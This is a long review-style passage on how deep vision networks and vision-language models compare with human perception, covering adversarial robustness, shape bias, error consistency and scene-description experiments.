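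If attacks work through interference, altered images should also activate more features than ordinary ones. In the last group of layers, the average number of active features rose from 126 on ordinary images to 351 on images altered in many small steps, but only to 128 on images altered in a single step. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the multi-step method is better at exploiting interference that has built up through the layers. That is plausible, but single-step changes can mislead a network without activating noticeably more features in its last layers, so interference may not be the full explanation.

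The causal argument is incomplete because nobody can yet raise or lower superposition directly in a real network. The ResNet-18 results show that adversarial training changes something that sparse autoencoders detect. Gorton and Lewis could not think of anything other than a change in superposition that would explain this, but if a network responded to less of the image's fine detail, its activations might also be easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct. They accept that superposition may be one cause among several and that its share is unknown.

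Their explanation of the experiment with wrong-looking labels is also untested. They propose that the altered images contain interfering combinations of genuinely useful features that a new network can learn from. This would require separately trained networks to store features in fairly similar arrangements, because otherwise a combination that interferes in one network would mean little in another.

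### Joining the two accounts

The feature account and the superposition account are compatible. A network could learn so many faint but predictive patterns from the images that it has to pack them into overlapping directions. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the toy model to connect the two accounts. On this view, adversarial training makes a network stop using its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less.

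With ordinary toy data, adversarially trained models dropped more features than standard ones at four levels of sparsity. The dropped features tended to have the most harmful interference. Elimadi then created inputs with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6 to represent robust features, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2 to represent non-robust features. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, while the standard model kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

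The match is exact, but the way Elimadi set up the data made it likely. For these inputs, 10% of the average length is about 1 or more, at least five times the largest value a weak feature can have. An attack of that size can completely overwhelm a weak feature, so representing it does little to improve the model's performance. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels because the effect appeared consistently in that range.

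A larger gap is that the toy model has no classes. Its weak features are weak by definition, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features predict what a photograph shows. Elimadi acknowledges that the model only approximates that idea and proposes testing it with sparse autoencoders in real networks. The result shows that the two accounts can fit together in a simple system, but the same link in an image classifier remains a hypothesis.

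### What people notice

Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, because a network's use of a predictive pattern looks like a mistake only in comparison with people. The comparison assumes that people make little use of such patterns. People's failure to notice a change is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, since a change too faint to notice could still affect a quick or difficult judgement. To test the assumption, an experimenter has to ask people what the altered image shows as well as whether it looks different.

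People's responses also depend on which network the experimenter used to compute the change. The non-robust features extracted from an ordinary network look like noise, while those from an adversarially trained network contain recognisable edges and combinations of colours. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *MAME*, cite work by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2024) showing that changes aimed at a network's high-level activity can shift an image's category for people as well as for the network. They include it among findings that robust networks agree with people at higher levels of processing.

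Given that finding, it is too simple to call networks fragile and people stable. An adversarially trained network can respond to some of the same small changes as people, presumably because its training has stopped it from using many of the patterns that only networks use.

### Images that a person or a network treats as the same

An adversarial perturbation changes a network's response to an image, even though the original and altered images look alike to a person. A network can also respond identically to two images that a person can easily tell apart. Vision scientists call physically different images metamers if a given observer, human or artificial, treats them as the same.

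The classic example of metamers comes from colour vision. People have three types of colour sensor, so two mixtures of light with different wavelengths look identical if they affect all three types equally. Finding which mixtures match helped researchers work out that there are three types. Similarly, a network's metamers show what information it discards.

Feather and colleagues applied this idea to deep networks in 2019 and 2023. In Kamao and colleagues' description of the approach, researchers adjust noise until a network responds to it as it does to a target image, then ask people whether the two seem equivalent. If people easily tell them apart, the network has discarded information that people keep. Gatys and colleagues' synthetic brick walls, which had an irregular layout, failed in much the same way. In Feather and colleagues' comparison, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 came closest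 to people.

This method tests people only on images that a network has produced. Kamao and colleagues reversed it by starting from a photograph and gradually changing it until people could notice the difference. They thus measured human metamers, images that people treat as the same although the network responds to them differently.

They used the adversarially trained ResNet-50 to define the changes. For an early, a middle and a late layer, they computed Gram matrices for 1,000 photographs and found the main directions in which those matrices vary. They then altered a photograph along one of these directions. Eight people saw the original and the altered version for 200 ms each, followed by a repeat of one of them, and had to say which one was repeated. The change became smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after an error. The final estimate was the size of change at which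 people would be right 70.7% of the time.

People needed larger changes to notice an alteration based on the early layer. The scales of the three layers are not directly comparable, so the researchers also measured how much the pictures themselves differed at the threshold, using contrast and three measures of image similarity. All four measures gave broadly the same result. Any step in these directions changes the network's response, so a large change that people miss indicates poor agreement between people and the network. Agreement was worst in the early layer.

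This is surprising because the early layers of CNNs were inspired by cells in the first visual area of the brain. Kamao and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50's first-layer filters, at 7 by 7 pixels, are too small to capture broad variations in brightness. The result also fits De Paolis and colleagues' finding that Gram matrices from deeper layers usually agreed better with human texture classes.

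The experiment tested one network and eight people, and every image appeared at least four degrees from the centre of gaze, where vision is less sharp. Between four and twelve degrees, thresholds rose by about 40% for the early layer and about 13% for the late layer. Part of the difference between layers could therefore arise because people see fine detail poorly away from the centre, and the difference might be smaller for images they look at directly.

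### Fine and coarse detail

People and networks may respond to different patterns because they rely on different spatial frequencies. Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness varies across an image. Broad areas of light and dark have a low frequency, and fine detail such as individual hairs has a high one. If networks depended on high frequencies and people on lower ones, faint pixel patterns could affect a network but hardly change what people recognize.

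Subramanian and colleagues (2023) found that people recognise objects using a narrow band of middle frequencies, which they call the human channel. They also found that differences between this band and the frequencies networks use are linked to the networks' shape bias and their vulnerability to perturbations.

Such a link does not show that the choice of frequencies causes the vulnerability. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge*, tested whether it does in two ways. They first examined CNNs trained to match activity in successive visual areas of the human brain, because earlier work had found that such networks become more robust. Matching higher areas made the networks rely more on low frequencies and on the human channel, and less on high frequencies.

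They then trained other networks to favour low frequencies or the human channel directly, by filtering the images or adding noise that obscured the unwanted frequencies. Neither preference made the networks more robust or their internal representations more human-like. A preference for human frequencies therefore seems to accompany robustness without being enough to produce it.

The work was a conference poster whose published summary gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how small a benefit the researchers could have detected. The second experiment is still the more informative evidence, because it changed the supposed cause directly. It is still unclear what the networks gained from matching brain activity, if it was not the choice of frequencies.

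### Whether more human-like networks are more robust

The brain-matched networks suggest that making a network more human-like can make it harder to mislead. If this were true in general, a network's resemblance to people should predict its robustness. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel checked this for 144 networks, using 105 tests from the Brain-Score collection. They grouped the tests as neural, behavioural or engineering. The engineering tests mostly measure accuracy on ordinary and distorted images.

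They used AutoAttack to measure how many ImageNet photographs each network still classified correctly when each pixel could change by up to a quarter, a half or a whole brightness step on a 255-step scale. The table shows how much of the variation in this accuracy each average score accounts for.

| Average score | Quarter step | Half step | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
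| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

A network's average resemblance to people or brains is therefore a poor predictor of its robustness, particularly against the larger changes. In an earlier version of the study, Hoak and colleagues tested 118 networks and found somewhat higher figures, up to 13% for the neural average and 27% for the engineering average, but reached the same conclusion.

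Some individual tests predicted robustness better than the averages did, including shape bias on cue-conflict images and a comparison with how neurons in the second visual area respond to textures. Hoak and colleagues conclude that networks are more robust if they process texture as biological vision does and classify objects by shape. They call some of these tests strong predictors, but the scale on their chart of correlations runs only from −0.4 to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation. With 105 tests and three sizes of change, a few of the weaker correlations would appear by chance.

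Adversarial training could also explain the link between robustness and shape bias. Some of the 144 networks were trained this way, which makes networks robust and, as Kim and colleagues found, can raise their shape bias without making them better at recognising shapes. It could therefore produce the correlation even if using shape contributed nothing to robustness. Repeating the analysis without those networks would help to separate the two explanations.

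How robust a network appears also depends on how robustness is measured. Hoak and colleagues had to leave out seven networks with a first stage modelled on the brain's first visual area, because AutoAttack did not run properly on them. Earlier research had reported that this design improves robustness. Hoak and colleagues suspect that it may instead have interfered with the methods used to search for harmful changes, making the networks appear more robust than they were.

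## Larger and language-trained models compared with people

By 2021, researchers could compare people with networks trained on hundreds of millions of images, far more than ImageNet contains, and some of these networks had learned from captions instead of category labels. Whether these networks are more like people depends on the measure, and the measures can move in opposite directions. Their accuracy on distorted images has matched people's, and in many tests passed it. Their shape bias has also risen greatly, but error consistency, which reflects how much a network's errors fall on the same images as people's, has improved much less. A fourth measure is the similarity of internal representations, meaning how well a network's activity matches brain recordings, or how similarly it represents images that people find alike.

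### Counting shared errors

Two accurate observers agree on most images simply because both are usually right. Error consistency removes this chance agreement. If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share of images that both get right or both get wrong should be

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If c_obs is the share found in the experiment, then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

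This is Cohen's kappa. A value of 0 means the observers agree no more often than expected by chance, 1 means they err on exactly the same images, and a negative value means they tend to err on different ones.

Suppose two observers are each right on 80 of 100 images. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 76%, then κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, and they both miss 8 images, compared with the 4 expected by chance.

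Unequal accuracy limits how high κ can be. If a network is right on 95% of images and a person on 80%, κ cannot exceed about 0.35, even if the person misses every image that the network misses.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues applied this measure to the cue-conflict images. The average κ was 0.331 between pairs of people, but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. AlexNet, though older and less accurate, scored slightly higher at 0.080. Values between people and CNNs were also near zero for line drawings, which contain no misleading texture. CORnet-S predicted brain activity comparatively well and had the best Brain-Score at the time, but its mistakes matched those of ResNet-50 (0.711) far more than those of people (0.066).

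### What more data changed

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 networks and 17 sets of altered images. Ninety people completed 85,120 trials under the standard conditions. Several people saw the same images, so their errors could be compared. Five sets consisted of sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and photographs in the style of paintings. The other twelve used distortions such as noise, blur, low contrast and rotation, most at several strengths.

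The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 17 sets. BiT-M and SWSL are families of CNNs trained on large image collections, and ViT-L is a large vision transformer. Noisy Student is a CNN trained on 300 million images with machine-generated labels.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
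| ViT-L | 1 million | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |

The gap in accuracy had largely closed, and the best networks matched or beat people on most of the sets. ViT-L trained on 14 million images was more accurate on average than people, and Noisy Student was much more accurate than people. But people saw each image for only 200 ms and might have done better with more time.

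The gap in error consistency remained. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a value of about 0.39 for pairs of people on this benchmark. CLIP came closest, at 0.281. Noisy Student was nearly twice as accurate as AlexNet but hardly more consistent with people, although its high accuracy may have limited its consistency score.

The average also combines image sets with quite different results. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images, people were still more accurate than the networks, and more accurate networks made more human-like errors. On sketches, CLIP and SWSL agreed more with people than with other networks. On the other twelve sets, where the best networks were more accurate than people, further gains in accuracy did not make their errors more human-like.

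#### Why CLIP did better

CLIP differed from the standard networks in its data, its captions and its architecture, and Geirhos and colleagues tried to separate the effects of each. The amount of data could not fully explain CLIP's advantage, since Noisy Student had trained on a similar number of images. To test whether CLIP simply had better labels, they used it to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. This network was no more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50. A version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 in place of the transformer did poorly on most of the altered images. CLIP's advantage seems to have depended on combining caption training with the transformer, since neither was enough alone.

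Across all 52 networks, training on a large dataset was the strongest predictor of both accuracy and error consistency. These were existing networks with many other differences, so the analysis can't isolate the effect of data. A comparison between networks also suggests that data matters. On edge drawings, a ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.68 with VGG-16, a different design trained on the same photographs, and only 0.10 with another ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet. On silhouettes, however, the two values were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.67. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same images tend to find the same shortcuts, in which case a new architecture trained on existing data would often repeat the mistakes of earlier networks.

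### Shape bias in larger networks

As of 2023, the image classifier with the highest shape bias was ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion adjustable weights, trained on about 4 billion images. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87%, below the human figure of 96%. The researchers trained the model further on ImageNet at three image sizes, and which version was most human-like depended on the measure. The version for the smallest images was the most accurate on altered images, the middle one had the 87% shape bias, and the one for the largest images had the highest error consistency with people.

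*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports that the only models then known to reach the human score were image generators that researchers had turned into classifiers. But Chang Ortega and colleagues cite 2026 work in which blurring the input to an ordinary classifier reproduced part of the generators' advantage. Blur removes fine texture, so a high score may partly reflect lost information rather than better recognition of shape.

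A higher shape bias doesn't reliably make a model's errors more human-like. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) describes a ResNet and a vision transformer that were trained further on altered images. Shape bias rose in both, but the ResNet's error consistency with people fell and the transformer's did not change significantly.

Adversarial training also raises shape bias. The 2021 comparison tested five versions of ResNet-50 trained this way. From the weakest training to the strongest, error consistency rose from 0.178 to 0.240, but accuracy on altered images fell from 54.5% to 50.1%.

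### Changing shape bias with a prompt

In VLMs that write text, the picture usually passes through a vision encoder, often CLIP's, before it reaches the language model. Gavrikov and colleagues tested how this arrangement affects shape bias. They showed a wide range of VLMs the cue-conflict images in two tasks. In one, the model chose the best description from 16 lettered options. In the other, it wrote a short caption, which a separate language program matched to a category.

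The VLMs mostly favoured shape, scoring from 52.9% to 73.8% on the multiple-choice task. Models that could do both tasks averaged 61.6% with multiple choice and 63.9% with captions. The score leaves out answers that match neither cue, so it does not reflect that OpenAI's GPT-4V refused about 10% of the multiple-choice questions and wrote captions too general to indicate any category for 60% of the images.

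Most of the VLMs had a higher shape bias than CLIP ViT-L/14, a common encoder in such models, which scored roughly 60%. Language processing can change the balance between the cues, but not consistently towards shape. When Gavrikov and colleagues compared each of 11 VLMs with its own encoder, shape bias was higher in five VLMs and lower in six. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction, and they ranged from a rise of 7.4 points to a fall of 9.5.

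The changes show that the encoder passes on information about both cues. The language model then seems to settle on one. In three models that allowed this analysis, nearly all the probability went to a single answer. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture categories were the two most probable answers in only 17.7% of cases. So when a model labels the elephant-skinned cat "cat", its second most probable answer usually isn't "elephant".

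Gavrikov and colleagues next changed the question they asked the models. Asking for the texture generally shifted the answers more than asking for the shape, probably because the models already leaned towards shape. They also had a language model write new prompts, using the shape bias and accuracy of each attempt to improve the next. With these prompts, the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49% to 72%, while its accuracy (the share of answers that matched either cue) hardly changed. The search used the test images, so the same prompts might have a smaller effect on new images. Still, the experiment shows that prompts can shift a model's shape bias by a large amount without retraining.

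The prompts also affected the preference between coarse and fine detail, which the researchers tested with images that combined the low spatial frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. InternVL-Chat 1.1's preference for the coarse image ranged from 32.9% to 38.6% depending on the prompt, a much narrower range than for shape.

A VLM's shape bias therefore depends on the prompt as well as the images. A ten-point difference between two VLMs means little if the researchers used different prompts, or if one model is more sensitive to wording.

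People respond to instructions too. In the original cue-conflict study, their shape bias fell to about 70% when the experimenters asked for the texture. A fair comparison between people and VLMs needs equivalent instructions, ideally in several versions.

### Changes during CLIP's training

A model's shape bias also changes during training. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, tested saved versions of an open-source CLIP model, from its random starting weights to the 65th stage of training. For each cue-conflict image, they checked whether CLIP matched it more closely to the name of its shape or the name of its texture.

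With more training, the model became more like people on three measures. Its strong early preference for texture declined steadily, it became less sensitive to random noise, and it got better at classifying ordinary photographs.

Another measure showed the opposite trend. The researchers compared people's quality ratings of distorted photographs with how far each distortion changed CLIP's representation of the photograph. The match peaked early and then declined. A person can recognise a cat in a slightly noisy picture and also notice the noise. As CLIP got better at recognising objects in distorted pictures, its representations became a poorer guide to how noticeable the distortions were to people.

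Hernández-Cámara and colleagues suggest that a single shift from local detail towards more abstract features explains these changes. Across the saved versions, texture bias correlated with the match to quality ratings at 0.85. But any two quantities that decline together during training will be correlated, whether or not they have a common cause. The study also followed only one model.

### Which parts of an image matter

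Networks can also get the right answer from different parts of the image than people do. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022), by Fel and colleagues, compares estimates of which pixels most influenced the answers of 84 networks with maps of the regions that people find useful for recognising objects. Some of the maps come from ClickMe, in which participants clicked on the informative parts of a picture.

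Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy matched the human maps less well. This held for three sets of human data and for the main types of network, including some of the largest and some with adversarial training. For example, a person may identify a cat mainly from its face, while a more accurate network gets its extra accuracy from other regions that also predict the label.

Clicks show which regions people consider informative, which may differ from those they use in a 200 ms glance, and the pixel maps for networks are also only estimates. But networks can avoid the trade-off between accuracy and similarity to people. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so Fel and colleagues added an objective that rewarded networks for relying on the same regions as people. The resulting networks combined high accuracy with a better match.

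Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) evaluated more than 600 networks trained under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. Larger models continued to match behaviour in object recognition more closely, but their match with neural activity levelled off. This agrees with *Beyond accuracy*, where Brain-Score and error consistency were at most weakly related.

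### Comparing errors at equal difficulty

Averages over many distortions can mislead because some images are nearly impossible for people. If two people are guessing, their errors will not agree, so there is no human pattern for a network to match. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the human data from the 2021 comparison to account for this.

They first converted each person's accuracy p into l = log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out differences near 0% and 100%. They then measured the difficulty of each distortion at each strength by

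Δ = (mean l for distorted images − mean l for undistorted images) / s

where s is the standard deviation of l for undistorted images. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, l falls from 2.94 to 1.39. With s = 0.5, Δ is about −3.1. The same scale applies to blur, noise and every other distortion, because it depends only on how much harder people find the images.

The 65 distorted conditions and the undistorted images fell into four groups, from easy to practically unrecognisable. In the hardest group, people did no better than chance and agreed little with one another, so Xu and colleagues concentrated on the two middle groups. They measured error consistency and how often two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer.

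Vision-language models were the most consistently similar to people across these two groups. When the distortion was mild, several networks came close to people in choosing the same wrong category, but people still agreed more with one another than with the networks about which images were hard. The results for other designs are unclear. According to the paper's abstract, CNNs matched people better than vision transformers under mild distortion and worse under strong distortion, but the introduction reports the opposite.

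### Generating images and naming them

Large networks often differ from small ones in training objective as well as size and data. Chang Ortega and colleagues varied the objective alone. Discriminative training teaches a network which label y belongs to an image x. Generative training teaches it which images are probable, whatever their labels. The two parts add up to the probability of an image and label together:

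log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The same network can learn both to label images and to model them. The researchers gave labeling a weight of 1 − α in training and modeling a weight of α, after rescaling the two so that they had a comparable influence. With α = 0 the network learned only to label images, and with α = 1 only to model them. They trained versions at 11 values of α, with the same architecture and data for each test.

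They compared these networks with people on six kinds of test: the similarity of small image patches, the glossiness of surfaces, uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, error consistency on distorted images, shape bias, and the regions people clicked in ClickMe. The networks always matched people best at an intermediate setting of α, often near 0.5.

None of the best results fell at either end, but this is fairly weak evidence. If the best of the 11 settings were random for each of the six kinds of test, all six would avoid both ends about 30% of the time. A network with α = 1 also never learns from labels, so one would not expect it to excel at naming objects. The clustering near the middle is stronger evidence. It suggests that having to model the image preserves information that a network trained on labels alone could discard.

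### Learning from human similarity judgements

A more direct approach is to train networks on human judgements. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) starts from the observation that networks do not capture well all the levels at which people organise what they know. People distinguish one dog from another, but they also group dogs with other animals and separate animals from vehicles.

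One study trained a "teacher" network to imitate human similarity judgements, then used its representations to adjust existing vision models. The adjusted models matched people's judgements and uncertainty more closely on a range of similarity tasks. They also did better on several ordinary machine-learning tasks and under changed conditions.

The improvement on similarity tasks is partly what the network was trained for, so the improvement under changed conditions is more informative. It suggests that human judgements contain useful information that the original training missed. Like the ClickMe objective, this method was meant to make the network more human-like by changing what it learned from rather than by increasing its size.

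### Hidden objects and slanted surfaces

Tests with partly hidden objects again show that a network's accuracy may not indicate how closely its errors match people's. In *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) covered photographs with circular patches that left between 7% and 100% of the image visible. Twenty-seven people sorted the pictures into the usual 16 categories after a brief glimpse of each. The researchers also tested 24 networks on the same pictures. The language-trained networks were classifiers built on encoders such as CLIP's, and did not write text.

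Several of these networks were more accurate than people, even when most of the picture was covered. One network trained on more than 100 million images without language also beat people, so language training may not be necessary for high accuracy. Most networks trained on fewer images did much worse. They often answered "clock" or "bottle", perhaps because the circular patches resembled parts of those objects.

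People resembled one another more than any network resembled them, both in which categories were difficult and, by a wider margin, in which mistakes they made. Networks trained with language made some of the same mistakes as people, such as confusing dogs with bears and trucks with cars, but even the best two agreed with people only about half as much as people agreed with one another.

Judging slant from texture is harder still for VLMs. When a tiled floor slopes away from the viewer, its tiles look smaller and more compressed, which helps indicate its angle. People who judge slant from such cues make systematic errors that vary gradually with the surface and viewing conditions. CNNs reproduce several of these errors when trained without labels, but not when trained with labels.

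When asked to judge a surface's slant, VLMs of several families and sizes give only a few answers, such as 0, 25 or 45 degrees in either direction, and these depend little on the actual slant or on the surface's curvature. Examples in the prompt don't solve the problem, and extra training on the task only partly does. The vision encoder may still contain information about the slant that the model fails to turn into a graded answer in words, so a poor written answer does not by itself show which part of the model failed.

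In most of these tests, people and networks give one label or one simple judgement per image. This makes answers easy to score and lets both do nearly the same task. But someone looking at a street scene can also describe who is doing what, which objects matter and what would change if one of them were missing. A network could match people's accuracy, shape bias and errors on 16 categories without being able to do any of that.

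## Comparing people and models on whole scenes

The label "dog" is correct for a photograph whether a child is washing the dog or running away from it. BagNets showed that small patches are often enough to produce such a label, so a correct label can't show that a network has grasped how the objects, people and setting combine. It also can't show that the network has failed to do so, since a model could recognise the dog by its fur and the child by the curve of a cheek, and still work out that the child is washing the dog. Testing whether a network has grasped the scene requires a question whose answer depends on how the parts of the scene combine.

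Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) extend the comparison from objects to scenes in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*. They point out that research on texture, faint pixel patterns and other local cues has mostly used simple tasks such as naming an object, so it is unclear how VLMs compare with people when a picture contains many things.

### Objects of the wrong size

One way to test whether an observer takes account of a scene is to put something in it that doesn't fit. Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017) did this by changing the size of objects in *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*. Sixty people searched 42 computer-generated scenes for a named object, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom, and had one second to say whether it was there. Half of the scenes contained the object, and in a third of those it was in its usual place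 but three to four times too large.

In these scenes, people missed the giant objects more often than the normal ones, by about 13 percentage points, although a larger target is normally easier to find on a plain background. Even when people looked straight at the object, with their gaze landing within two degrees of it, they missed 24% of the giant ones and 12% of the normal ones. When the researchers enlarged the whole scene, so that the toothbrush was just as big on the screen but in proportion to the sink, people found it almost every time. The gap between giant and normal objects was smaller in the last of the five blocks of trials, so people seem to have adjusted to the giant objects.

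The researchers then tested three object detectors, which attach a probability to each box they draw. Across 43 scenes, the detectors gave giant objects probabilities no lower than those for normal ones, and they were better than people at finding the giant objects. But ignoring size relative to the scene also led to errors. Faster R-CNN, one of the three, gave a probability of 0.5 that a computer keyboard five times as large as a nearby hand was a cell phone. Sixty other people rarely made this kind of mistake on the same pictures. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that people miss giant objects because they discard anything of an implausible size, which is a sensible strategy for avoiding false alarms.

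The contrast depends partly on the kind of network. Engineers design detectors to find every object in a picture. *Could simplified stimuli change how the brain performs visual search tasks?* reports that detectors performed perfectly however many objects a simple display contained, while a network trained to give one label per image had limits like those of people. The 2017 comparison also compared a network's probability with a person's hurried yes or no, and it came before VLMs that write descriptions. It is still a clear case of an object-finding test that favoured systems that ignored the scene.

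### Removing one object at a time

To find out which objects matter to a scene's meaning, Wen and colleagues remove them one by one and measure how much descriptions of the picture change. They call the measure Counterfactual Semantic Saliency. It needs only a model's written answers, so it also works for commercial models whose internal workings are secret. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Choose the objects.** GPT-4o, a VLM from OpenAI, lists the objects in a photograph, leaving out background such as sky and ground. Another model, SAM3, marks the pixels that belong to each one. Neighbouring objects with the same name count as one, so a heart made of candles is a single object. The researchers drop anything that covers more than 30% of the picture.
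2. **Remove each object.** An image generator, Nano Banana 2, makes a copy of the photograph without the object and fills the gap with plausible background, which is called inpainting. Two people check each copy to make sure the object has gone.
3. **Collect descriptions.** The model describes the original photograph five times and each edited copy five times.
4. **Compare meanings.** An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, such that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The comparison uses the cosine similarity between these lists.

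Let d_j be one of the N descriptions of the original, d′_k one of the N descriptions of the copy without object o, and E the function that turns a sentence into numbers. Then

Counterfactual Semantic Saliency of o = 1 − (1/N²) Σ_j Σ_k cos(E(d_j), E(d′_k))

Five descriptions of each picture give 25 pairs. If their similarities average 0.70, the object scores 0.30. An object that nobody mentions still scores above zero, because two descriptions of the same picture rarely use the same words. The scores are therefore most useful for ranking objects within one scene.

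The photographs came from OSIE, a collection of 700 everyday scenes that researchers use to study eye movements. After checking, the set contained 307 scenes and 1,306 edited copies, with three to six copies per scene. In total, 227 people wrote 16,603 usable descriptions, about ten for each picture. Nobody saw two versions of the same scene, because anyone who had seen the original would know what was missing. People and models received the same request, to guess in one sentence what might be happening and leave out objects that don't help explain it. People were also told to look carefully, so the task was very different from sorting a picture shown for 200 ms.

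#### A worked example

Suppose a scene has three removable objects with these invented scores:

| Object | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The most important object in a scene is the one whose removal changes descriptions of the scene the most. Top-object agreement is the share of scenes in which this object is the same for people's descriptions and the model's.

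Kendall's tau compares the whole ranking, one pair of objects at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

People rank A above both B and C, while the model ranks A below both. People and the model both rank B above C. One pair is therefore in the same order and two are reversed, so τ = (1 − 2) / 3 = −1/3. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are exactly opposite. With three objects, τ can take only four values, and 98 of the 307 scenes had only three objects, so the average over many scenes is much more informative than the result for any one scene.

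### How closely the models agreed with people

Wen and colleagues tested 19 VLMs, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini as well as models that anyone can download. They measured how well people agree with one another by splitting the ten descriptions of each edited picture into two groups of five and comparing the groups.

| | Two groups of people | Models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Same top object | 73% | 57% to 65% |
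| Average Kendall's τ | 0.58 | 0.37 to 0.51 |

Every model scored significantly below the human figure on both measures, but well above chance. Given the number of objects in each scene, a random pick would match people's top object about 25% of the time. The models' scores were between two thirds and five sixths of the way from that level to human agreement. By the same calculation, two groups of people put about 79% of object pairs in the same order, while a model and a group of people did so for about 69% to 76%.

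Two much simpler networks, trained without language to mark the objects that people find conspicuous, did worse at picking the top object. They matched people in 35% to 48% of scenes, depending on the network and how the researchers scored each object. On the full ranking, the better of the two reached a τ of 0.38, about level with the lowest-scoring VLM.

#### Which objects the models weighted differently

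For each of the 1,306 removed objects, the researchers recorded its area, how close it was to the centre, whether it was a person, and its low-level saliency. Low-level saliency is how strongly something stands out from its surroundings in brightness, colour and edge orientation. They then correlated each property with the scores.

The models' descriptions depended more than people's on whether the removed object was large, central or visually striking, and less on whether it was a person. All four properties were related to people's scores, so the differences are matters of degree.

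The four properties overlap, however. Large objects in photographs are often near the centre, and photographers tend to put people there too. Because Wen and colleagues correlated each property separately, the size bias could explain part of the centre bias. An analysis with all four properties in one model would help separate their effects.

The researchers next examined whether the models with the most exaggerated biases agreed least with people. The table shows the correlation across the 19 models between how far a model's sensitivity to a property differed from people's and how far the model fell short in choosing the top object.

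| Property | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Size | −0.61 | 0.021 |
| Low-level saliency | −0.37 | 0.127 |
| Closeness to centre | −0.23 | 0.264 |
| Person or not | −0.15 | 0.340 |

Only size reached significance, and Wen and colleagues call it the dominant factor behind the gap. It is the best candidate of the four, but the evidence that it drives the gap is modest. The correlation of −0.61 accounts for only about 38% of the variation between models. The usual correction for running four tests would raise the p-value from 0.021 to about 0.08, above the customary limit of 0.05. The 19 models also come from only six families, whose members share much of their training.

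The bias resembles one found in simpler experiments, where networks favoured whichever feature filled more pixels. Wen and colleagues suspect that it comes from the training pictures, in which the main subject is usually large and central, and from the captions, which usually describe that subject. They did not test this by training a model on other pictures.

### Whether the method could have produced the gap

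Every step of the procedure except the last comparison relies on another model, and each of these models could distort the result. Wen and colleagues checked several of them.

The measured difference between two sentences depends on the embedding model. When the researchers replaced it with two others, the rankings of all the removed objects hardly changed, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.98, and the gap between models and people remained. One finding became weaker, because with one of the replacements fewer models differed significantly from people in their sensitivity to low-level saliency. All three embedding models could still miss the same differences in meaning, and the researchers didn't ask people to judge how much the meaning of the descriptions had changed.

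The edited pictures are another possible source of error. An image generator fills a gap with what it predicts should be there, and it sometimes alters other parts of the picture. When it removed a television, for example, it also removed the pink glow on the wall behind. The researchers repeated the removals with an older inpainting model of a different type, and the results held. They also measured changes outside the removed object. These changes were only weakly related to the object's size (a correlation of −0.17), and they affected people's descriptions and those of nearly all the models to a similar degree, so they can't explain the size bias.

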